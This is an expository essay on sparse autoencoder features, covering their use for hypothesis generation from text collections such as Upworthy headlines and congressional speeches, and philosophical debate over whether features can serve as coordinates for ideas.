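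In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for features that correspond to personality traits. They generated pairs of texts with the same situation and sentence structure but opposite behaviour, such as an extravert's and an introvert's. They selected features that were active much more often in one side of the pairs, then kept those that shifted the model's writing steadily as the steering strength changed. Researchers could use the same method to look for a collectivism feature, with individualism as its opposite. But people in many countries hold collectivist values, so such a feature would not represent the outlook of any one culture.

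To test whether a feature captures a country's outlook rather than stereotypes about it, researchers could collect accounts of the same event by writers from that country and another, all in one language, and remove names and stereotyped details. They could add texts in which outsiders describe the country using many stereotypes. A feature for the country's outlook should be active on the accounts by its own writers and inactive on those by outsiders. Readers from both countries would need to check that the edited accounts still express different outlooks, because the editing might remove them.

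## Using features to find the ideas in a collection of texts

An SAE can help a researcher find the ideas in a collection of texts, such as 100,000 political speeches, if it is trained on embeddings, each of which represents a whole text as one list of numbers. Each feature then has a single strength per text, so the researcher can count the texts on which it is active, compare groups of texts, or test whether it predicts an outcome such as the speaker's party. Because the researcher is studying the texts rather than the embedding model, a feature's label has to be true of the texts, whether or not the model relies on that feature.

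### From headlines to hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe HypotheSAEs, a method for finding properties of texts that predict an outcome. One of their examples used headlines from Upworthy, a website known for attention-grabbing ones. Upworthy had tested several headlines for the same article by showing each visitor one at random. The researchers paired the most and least clicked headline from each test and looked for properties that distinguished the winners. They used about 8,800 pairs to find the properties and 1,000 to choose settings, and kept 4,400 for a final check. The procedure had five steps:

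1. An OpenAI embedding model converted each headline into 1,536 numbers.
2. The researchers trained two small TopK SAEs on these embeddings, one with 256 features and one with 32, to get both narrow and broad features.
3. They subtracted one headline's feature strengths from the other's and fitted a formula that predicted the winner from the differences. An L1 penalty pushed most of the formula's weights to zero, and they adjusted it until exactly 20 features were left.
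4. For each of these features, GPT-4o compared ten headlines that activated it strongly with ten that activated it weakly, and wrote a label for the difference. The researchers generated three labels per feature and kept the one that best separated 100 strong examples from 100 weak ones.
5. GPT-4o-mini read the 4,400 unused pairs and decided which labels fitted each headline. The researchers then tested whether these decisions predicted the winners.

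The weak examples in step 4 serve as near misses, so an overly broad label is less likely to score well. In step 5 the SAE plays no part, and each label has to predict clicks by itself. Because 20 labels give chance 20 opportunities, the researchers required each to be significant at 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025. Fifteen passed, including these:

| Property of the headline | Difference in share of winners |
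|---|---|
| Evokes discomfort or embarrassment | +0.16 |
| Refers to being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +0.16 |
| Asks the reader a question | −0.12 |
| Mentions environmental issues | −0.15 |
| Mentions actions that benefit a community | −0.16 |

A difference of +0.16 could mean that 60 per cent of headlines with the property won, compared with 44 per cent of those without it. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, no single property scored above 0.58, and all 20 together scored 0.69. Since Upworthy assigned headlines at random, the headlines probably caused most of the differences in clicks. But a headline that mentions surprise may also be more vivid or mysterious, so the experiment does not show that surprise was the cause.

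Movva and colleagues also proved a limit on how much predictive power can disappear when a label replaces a feature. Let S be the size of the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

|S(label) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m measures how well the label matches the feature. It is the smaller of two shares: the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label. The number q is close to 1 when both the feature and the label are rare. If S(feature) is 0.3, m is 0.9 and q is 1, the difference for the label is at least 0.2.

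The guarantee is of little use for effects as small as those in the headlines, so the check on new texts is essential. The labels had an average F1 score of 0.84, and m cannot be higher than the F1 score. Even with an m of 0.84, a feature with a difference of 0.16 could have a label with no predictive power.

### Comparison with topic models and direct questioning

The researchers also used HypotheSAEs to predict star ratings from Yelp restaurant reviews and the speaker's party from speeches in the US Congress of 2005–07. They compared it with three other methods. BERTopic is a topic model that groups texts with similar embeddings. HypoGeniC shows labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per collection, and the table shows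 how many were significant on new texts.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

The test uses all 20 hypotheses together, so it favours methods that propose varied ones. HypoGeniC predicted the restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but its best hypotheses, such as disappointment with the whole experience, nearly restate the rating. HypotheSAEs proposed more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

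Three researchers rated the significant hypotheses for the headlines and speeches. They found 23 of HypotheSAEs' 30 both helpful and easy to interpret, compared with seven of BERTopic's 11. But BERTopic did better on one test with known answers, recovering the official topics of congressional bills, where its topic names were closer to the originals.

Some of this success comes from the rest of the procedure. When Movva and colleagues selected individual numbers from the embeddings instead of SAE features, 30 of the 60 hypotheses were still significant, compared with 45 with the SAE. The two versions predicted the outcomes almost equally well. But the labels fitted the SAE's features much better, with an average F1 score of 0.84, against 0.55 for the embedding numbers. The SAE mainly contributed a more varied set of properties that a language model could describe accurately.

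### Opinions and procedure in political speeches

An earlier study of the speeches had listed 300 short phrases that distinguished the parties. One of them, "oil companies", was more common among Democrats, but a reader can't tell from the phrase alone whether the speaker was praising or attacking them. The corresponding label from HypotheSAEs was about criticism of oil companies and the industry's practices. The label is closer to an idea than a topic is, because it includes the speaker's opinion. When the researchers raised the number of hypotheses from 20 to 100, they found that 33 were significant, and 28 of those still helped to predict the speaker's party after they controlled for the phrases.

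However, the property most strongly associated with Republicans was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which speakers use to speed up business. Republicans had the majority in both chambers and probably handled more of the routine business. A property can therefore distinguish two groups without being an idea that either holds.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to account for such circumstances when selecting features. This can also reveal differences that a simple comparison hides. Suppose Republicans criticise government spending more often than Democrats in debates on welfare, but less often in debates on defence. Across all debates the two differences could cancel out, and the feature for criticising government spending would seem irrelevant.

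Testing many features at once creates another statistical problem. The SAE for the speeches had 4,096 features, so a test that wrongly accepts 5 per cent of irrelevant features could accept about 200 by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) treats the features as hypotheses and recommends formal statistical tests designed for large sets of them.

### Maps of scientific literature

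Researchers can also map a collection of texts when they have no outcome to predict. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* did this for the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers, using a separate SAE for each field. The features covered subjects from broad to highly specialised, as well as humorous writing and criticism of scientific theories. Within a single SAE, the researchers found "families" of features, in which a common feature represents a broad subject and several rarer ones represent its parts. These families could serve as the regions of a map, with the narrower features as places inside them.

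GPT-4o labelled each feature, and GPT-4o-mini used the label to predict whether the feature was active on each of six other abstracts, three of which activated it. The median correlation between GPT-4o-mini's confidence and the right answer was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy, but only 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning. Features from smaller dictionaries scored higher, probably because they are broader and so easier to describe. The inactive abstracts were chosen at random, so few of them closely resembled the active ones, and the scores may be too high as a result.

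A map made from embeddings does not have to depend entirely on the size of the dictionary. In experiments by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, about 70 per cent of the features in 4,096-feature dictionaries had matches in every larger dictionary.

Users can also adjust a search by embedding a query, strengthening or weakening one of its features, rebuilding the embedding and looking for the papers closest to the result. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe LangSAE, which removes language-specific features from embeddings so that a search can match texts on the same subject in different languages.

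### Editing text through its features

A model that converts embeddings back into words can also turn an edited embedding into a new text. Linus Lee built a research tool called Prism that does this for single sentences. Lee trained SAEs on the embeddings of about 31 million sentences, and one SAE found around 8,000 features for subjects, tone, grammar and particular words. The simplest edit, like steering, adds a multiple of a feature's direction to a sentence's embedding.

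Because directions overlap, such an edit can also change other features. For example, strengthening a feature for the US government may also make a sentence more about economics. Lee reduced this problem by adjusting the new embedding in small steps until the SAE's encoder gave the desired strength for the chosen feature and the original strengths for the others. When Lee added a nautical theme to a sentence about software for thinkers and dreamers, the simple edit lost most of the original wording, while the adjusted edit kept the sentence's structure and changed the dreamers to swimmers.

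Lee also added features for history, baking and sailing to the same sentence. In the resulting sentence, research into Atlantic shipwrecks had enabled the development of modern cake decorations. All three themes appeared, so the features combined. But the edit specified only the themes, and the claim that one thing had enabled another came from the original sentence or from the model that wrote the new one. Lee chose the examples by hand, so they show what such edits can do but not how often they work. Asking a larger language model to rewrite the text was still more effective for general editing.

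### Features from a model that reads the texts

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B, applied Goodfire's SAE with 65,536 features to every token, and recorded each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. They did not train an SAE on embeddings. The texts can come from any source, because Llama only has to process them. But because the method keeps only the highest strength, a passing mention can count as much as the main subject.

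The researchers used these features to compare the answers of Grok-4 and nine other language models to 1,000 chat prompts. They looked for features that were active more often in Grok-4's answers than in any other model's, summarised them as hypotheses, and had a language model check each hypothesis against the answers. Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions about 20 percentage points more often than the others. For example, when a riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the basket, Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket. The researchers also had a language model look for differences directly by comparing pairs of answers. This method cost two to eight times as much, and the differences it found were smaller on average than those described by the SAE hypotheses.

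Pairs of features that are often active together can reveal unexpected patterns. In 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu 3, an open language model, features for mathematics in the prompts were often active alongside features for hope in the responses. Many of the mathematical answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, even on some programming problems that had several parts and a named character. A language model that searched the same data for correlations did not find this one.

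Choosing features by their labels lets a researcher decide which kind of similarity to group texts by. Ordinary embeddings grouped 1,000 solutions to school maths problems by subject, such as time, money or counting objects. When Jiang and colleagues used only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", the groups reflected how the solutions were written. One group used "first" and "then", another used "so" and "since", and a third went straight through the calculations. These are differences in wording, and the reasoning may be the same.

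The features also helped with searches for texts that have a property without mentioning it. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a search with ordinary embeddings returned a text about repetition, while a search with SAE features returned one that repeated itself. Across six collections, searches with features generally matched or beat the alternatives. They did best on material similar to the SAE's training data, and combining features with the strongest embedding method worked better than using either alone.

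### Discovery and action

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Detecting whether a text mentions dogs and making a model more flattering are actions, because the researcher chooses the concept beforehand. Finding out what makes people click on a headline is discovery, because the researcher is looking for the concept. SAEs have mostly performed worse than probes, prompts and plain directions at actions. "Unknown" means only that the researcher could not have named the answer in advance. For example, surprise is a familiar concept, but it was a discovery that it predicted clicks.

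This division makes sense because mistakes matter less in discovery than in detection. A feature for surprise that is active on only 60 per cent of surprising headlines is a poor detector, but those headlines may still be enough for a language model to label the feature correctly. The researcher can then check whether the label applies to each text without using the feature.

The comparisons with other methods support the argument, with some reservations. Peng and Movva led both the HypotheSAEs study and the paper that makes the argument, though the results of Jiang and colleagues come from a largely separate team. The competing language models were mainly GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are now old, and a current model might propose better hypotheses when asked directly. SAEs also did well at searching for a chosen property, which counts as acting on a known concept. Peng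 and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful for known concepts too, so the distinction describes where SAEs have a relative advantage and is not a strict rule.

Checking a label on new texts can expose a false hypothesis, but it cannot reveal an idea that has no feature in the dictionary. Movva and colleagues could predict the winning headlines noticeably better from the original embeddings than from all 288 features, by 0.08 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. Larger SAEs did not help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to learn from. The embeddings therefore contained some information about what makes people click that none of the features captured, so the method could not identify it.

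## Whether a set of features amounts to a space of ideas

Features can help researchers find ideas in a collection of texts, but a general map of ideas would need more than that. The hope that features could provide one rests on an argument like this:

1. Ideas consist of concepts.
2. Language models represent the concepts that people write about.
3. SAEs recover those concepts as features.
4. Features therefore give coordinates for ideas.

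Many philosophers agree that a proposition, a claim that can be true or false, consists of concepts. But the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* why a list of active concepts is not enough to identify the proposition a model is representing. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A feature for negation would help only if it was clear what it negated. Even knowing the full proposition would not show whether the model treats it as a fact, a goal or a supposition.

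Models represent many of the concepts people write about, but people seldom write down some of their concepts, such as those behind everyday customs. SAEs recover only some of what a model represents, as the missing London boroughs showed. Some features may also represent habits rather than concepts. Chalmers points out, for example, that a model can be sycophantic without using the concept of sycophancy.

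### The vocabulary of a language

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give a reason to expect that SAEs could recover many more of the right concepts. They compare a dictionary of features with the vocabulary of a language. A person who has to describe the view from a window each day in only a few words might invent new ones. If the view is usually a tree beside a sidewalk, the word "sidewalktree" seems useful. But to describe a tree by itself, the person would need a second invented word, "nosidewalk", and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree".

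| View | Using "tree" and "sidewalk" | Using "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" |
|---|---|---|
| A tree beside a sidewalk | 2 words | 1 word |
| A tree alone | 1 word | 2 words |
| A sidewalk alone | 1 word | Needs a third word, "notree" |

The ordinary words cover all three views with a smaller vocabulary, but this advantage depends on the person seeing a variety of views. If the person never sees a bare sidewalk and seldom sees a lone tree, the invented words give shorter descriptions on average.

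Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest that a similar pressure has shaped human languages. Swadesh lists contain concepts that have a word in nearly every language, such as "I", "knee", "river" and "to drink". They think their recovery theorem may help explain why languages share these concepts.

If they are right, any efficient system for describing the same world, whether a language or an SAE, would arrive at many of the same concepts. The features that recur across SAE dictionaries would then be good candidates for a shared list of concepts. The Swadesh lists are weak evidence for this convergence, because Swadesh chose concepts that he expected every language to have. The overlap also has simpler explanations, such as that people everywhere have knees and need to drink. Even a perfect shared vocabulary would not be a map of ideas. English and Japanese both have words for "river" and "year",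 but a dictionary of either language doesn't list everything people have thought about rivers and years.

### More combinations than features

A list of features is not a list of ideas, because an idea can combine several features. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million live features, and there are about 10⁶⁴ ways to choose ten of them.

There also could not be a feature for every idea. Claims of the form "A causes B" alone would require about 144 trillion features, one for each ordered pair of the 12 million concepts. Chalmers accepts that some features may represent whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, but rules out a feature for every proposition.

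Features could still serve as coordinates despite these numbers. Latitude and longitude give each place on Earth its own pair of numbers without listing every place. Features could chart ideas in the same way if each idea had its own combination of feature strengths and similar ideas had similar combinations.

### Who bites whom

Like the two claims about inflation and unemployment, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are different ideas made of the same concepts, and a plain sum of directions would give them the same coordinates. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe several ways in which a model could avoid this. One is to transform each direction according to its role before adding:

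activation = A × biter + B × victim

A and B are fixed grids of weights. Suppose the direction for "dog" is (1, 0) and the direction for "man" is (0, 1). In a simple case, A copies the biter's two numbers into the first half of a four-number list, and B copies the victim's two numbers into the second half.

| Sentence | Plain sum | Sum with roles |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
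| Man bites dog | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

An SAE trained on many such sentences could learn two features for each noun, one for the biter and one for the victim. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates "echo features", and leave open whether they are common in real models. Even if they are, a labelling model might label both dog features "dogs", and the map would lose a distinction that the SAE had found.

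In older models, the grammar of a sentence affected activations more than who did what to whom. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The activations for "the lawyer saved the author" were closer to those for "the author saved the lawyer" than to those for "the author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning. People judged the sentences with the same meaning to be more similar. The researchers also found little information about roles in any subset of the numbers in the activations, although some attention heads in one model, BERT, distinguished the roles.

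Newer models do hold this information. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models on 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. A linear probe on the activation at the end of a sentence identified the roles with 97.5 to 98.9 per cent accuracy when its training examples included the same pair. Probes that used the activation at the noun and were tested on a new pair were only 59 to 64 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models may represent roles differently for different nouns, or two pairs may have been too few for the probe to learn a general rule.

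The team also used the method of Gurnee and colleagues to isolate the part of each activation that represents concepts the model is ready to put into words. The probe identified roles from this part with only 57 to 59 per cent accuracy, slightly worse than from a random part of the same size. A readout that names the active concepts can therefore miss a relation that the activation contains. An SAE is a different kind of readout and might do better.

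Some relations may be hard to map because of how models store them. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. They found a grid in the activations for place names, with one axis for the order in which people appeared in the text and the other for the order of the relations. In a text saying that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, Berlin was in the cell for the second person and the second relation. Shifting activations along these axes made the model favour the answer in the neighbouring cell, and disturbing the activations along them reduced its accuracy much more than disturbing them along random directions.

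In another text, about a table made in Australia and a brush designed in France, the same cell holds France. A feature for this cell would have no fixed subject, so it would be of little use by itself for comparing texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) also found that order is unreliable for things mentioned in the middle of a text, where models rely more on other cues.

Other relations may not be in any single activation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on texts in which objects move between boxes, and found that the model does not store the overall state of the boxes at the last token. An SAE that reads one activation at a time cannot recover a relation that is spread over several activations.

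Chalmers suggests combining SAEs with probes that detect which concepts belong together. Feng and colleagues have built such a probe for simple texts. One part recognises names, another recognises countries, and a third uses a small set of directions to check which name goes with which country. Together they produce a claim such as "Greg lives in Italy". So far the method works only for kinds of claims that researchers choose in advance.

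### When a shovel becomes yellow

Some of a noun's features can also switch off when an adjective makes the phrase more specific, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives for each. Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the features active on the noun alone switched off, and the share rose as they added adjectives.

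In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used that information. Feature absorption is probably not the main cause of the loss, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce it, showed a similar pattern. Whatever the cause, a small change in an idea can move it a long way on a map that places ideas by their sets of active features.

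Other researchers have tried to model how features combine. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, gives the example of surprise, which suggests joy when it is about a birthday and anxiety when it is about a diagnosis. Claflin added a second network, with terms for single features and for pairs of features, to an SAE for a 3-billion-parameter model. This reduced the reconstruction error by 23 per cent, but about 95 per cent of the improvement came from the single-feature terms. *PolySAE* (2026) also adds interactions between features to the decoder.

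Interaction terms in the decoder may describe combined meanings better, but they cannot recover who did what to whom if the feature strengths don't record it. The decoder receives only these, so if "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same strengths, any decoder will reconstruct them identically. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later layers can also make the effects of two features reinforce or suppress each other, even if the decoder simply adds them.

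### Meaning from parts or from neighbours

Using features as coordinates assumes that each one has a meaning of its own. According to holism, a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether SAEs are evidence against this view. For a holist, "king" gets its meaning from its closeness to words such as "queen" and "prince". SAEs suggest that the meaning of "king" might instead be a mixture of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

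Grindrod argues that rebuilding an activation from features does not show that the features are parts of its meaning. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical. They could then rebuild different words from the same pieces, but the pieces would have nothing to do with what the words mean.

The features also don't look like basic parts of meaning. In a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four features from the dictionary for a one-layer model were clearly active on "growing". They responded to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to words that often come before "me" or "myself", and to verbs involving the body. The feature for "grow" provides most of the meaning. A random sample from Gemma 2 2B included features for salt, roofing materials and air conditioning, which seem too specific to be building blocks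 for other concepts. Grindrod adds that a dictionary with tens of millions of features has more features than a language has words, so training does not favor a small set of basic meanings.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised an older objection to breaking meanings into parts. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, that other part should make sense without colour, but it is hard to say what it could be. Feature strengths add to the problem, since it is unclear what "king" would mean with "royal" at half strength. Grindrod leaves this problem open, but suggests that strengths might help with another of Fodor's objections, that attempts to define words have rarely succeeded. Earlier definitions treated each part as either present or absent, and allowing degrees might work better.

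Grindrod concludes that features do not explain the meanings of words, and that both belong in one network whose links represent similarity. Such a network requires features to be separate, countable items, although activation space is continuous. For example, a direction always exists halfway between the features for salt and air conditioning, but one would not expect it to mean anything. In the weekday experiments of Gupta and colleagues, the positions between days likewise had no clear meaning.

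The case against treating features as parts rests on a few examples, mostly from small models. The holistic view also depends on distances between features being meaningful. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suspect that much of the closeness between features comes from features that mix several concepts. If so, Grindrod's network would lose many of its links in a larger dictionary.

Holism also affects how one could compare two maps. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two words may be close in one space and far apart in another, with nothing to decide which is right. Grindrod's answer is to check whether each word has the same nearest neighbours in both spaces. This works for words because both spaces have a point for the same word, such as "king". Two dictionaries often have different features, so researchers would have to match the features before comparing their neighbours.

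### Concepts as regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed a different geometry of concepts in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). The axes of a conceptual space are qualities such as hue, brightness and temperature, and a concept such as "red" is a region. The region normally has no gaps or dents, so any shade between two reds is also red.

| | Conceptual space | SAE dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| An axis is | A quality, such as hue | A learned feature |
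| "Red" is | A region of colours | One or more features |
| A point between two examples is | An intermediate case | Possibly meaningless |

In a conceptual space, the most typical examples of a concept lie near the middle of its region. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Bolik and colleagues tested whether SAE features reflect such judgements by comparing the features active on a category's name with those active on each member:

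overlap = number of features active on both ÷ number active on either

If "bird" and "robin" each activate 40 features and share 20 of them, they activate 60 distinct features in total, so their overlap is one third. In Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, rankings based on this overlap had almost no correlation with people's ratings. The features were also no better than the original activations at sorting words into human categories. But the overlap measure ignores how strongly each feature activates, so a different measure might recover more of the structure.

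Conceptual spaces are harder to build for abstract ideas. Hue and temperature are natural axes for colours and weather, but it is much less clear which axes would place "inflation" or "justice". An SAE can produce features for abstract subjects without anyone choosing axes first, but the distances between those features are harder to interpret than distances in a conceptual space.

### Ideas that nobody has had

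A dictionary learned from existing text could give coordinates to a new combination of familiar concepts if it can separate concepts that have never appeared together. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on artificial data. Suppose some recipes combine chocolate with sugar and others combine sugar with chilli, but none combine chocolate with chilli. Because chocolate always comes with sugar, an SAE could learn to detect chocolate partly from signs of sugar. It might then miss the chocolate in the first recipe for chocolate and chilli.

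The researchers created data with between 50 and 10,000 concepts and withheld some combinations from training. On those combinations, classifiers that used SAE features had no consistent advantage over ones that used the original data. When they supplied the true concept directions and searched for the best combination for each input, accuracy was about 97 per cent at every size. The same search with the SAE's own directions helped little, so the main problem was the directions the SAE had learned. More training data did not solve it. The researchers could not run this test on natural text, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts.

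Other new ideas relate familiar concepts in a new way. Before Darwin published his theory of natural selection, people had written about inheritance, variation, competition for food and the breeding of animals. Darwin argued that competition in nature could select which animals reproduce, as a breeder does. A text making this argument might activate many of the same features as a text that mentioned all these subjects without connecting them. A map based only on which features are active would then put the two texts close together and not show the new idea.

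An idea may also need a new concept. The physicist Rudolf Clausius introduced the term "entropy" in 1865, and an SAE trained only on earlier texts would probably have no feature for it. If a text explained entropy, the language model's activations could still represent the concept. The SAE might represent part of it with features for heat, temperature and engines, and leave the rest in the reconstruction error. But a large error would not reliably indicate a new idea, because SAEs also reconstruct some ordinary tokens poorly and lack features for many old but rare concepts.

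A new combination of concepts can have coordinates without being a good idea, as Linus Lee's sentence about shipwrecks and cake decorations shows. To test whether a map could be used to identify good ideas, researchers could train a language model and an SAE only on texts written before a certain year. They could then run later texts through both and check whether the features distinguish ideas that proved important from nonsense made of the same concepts.
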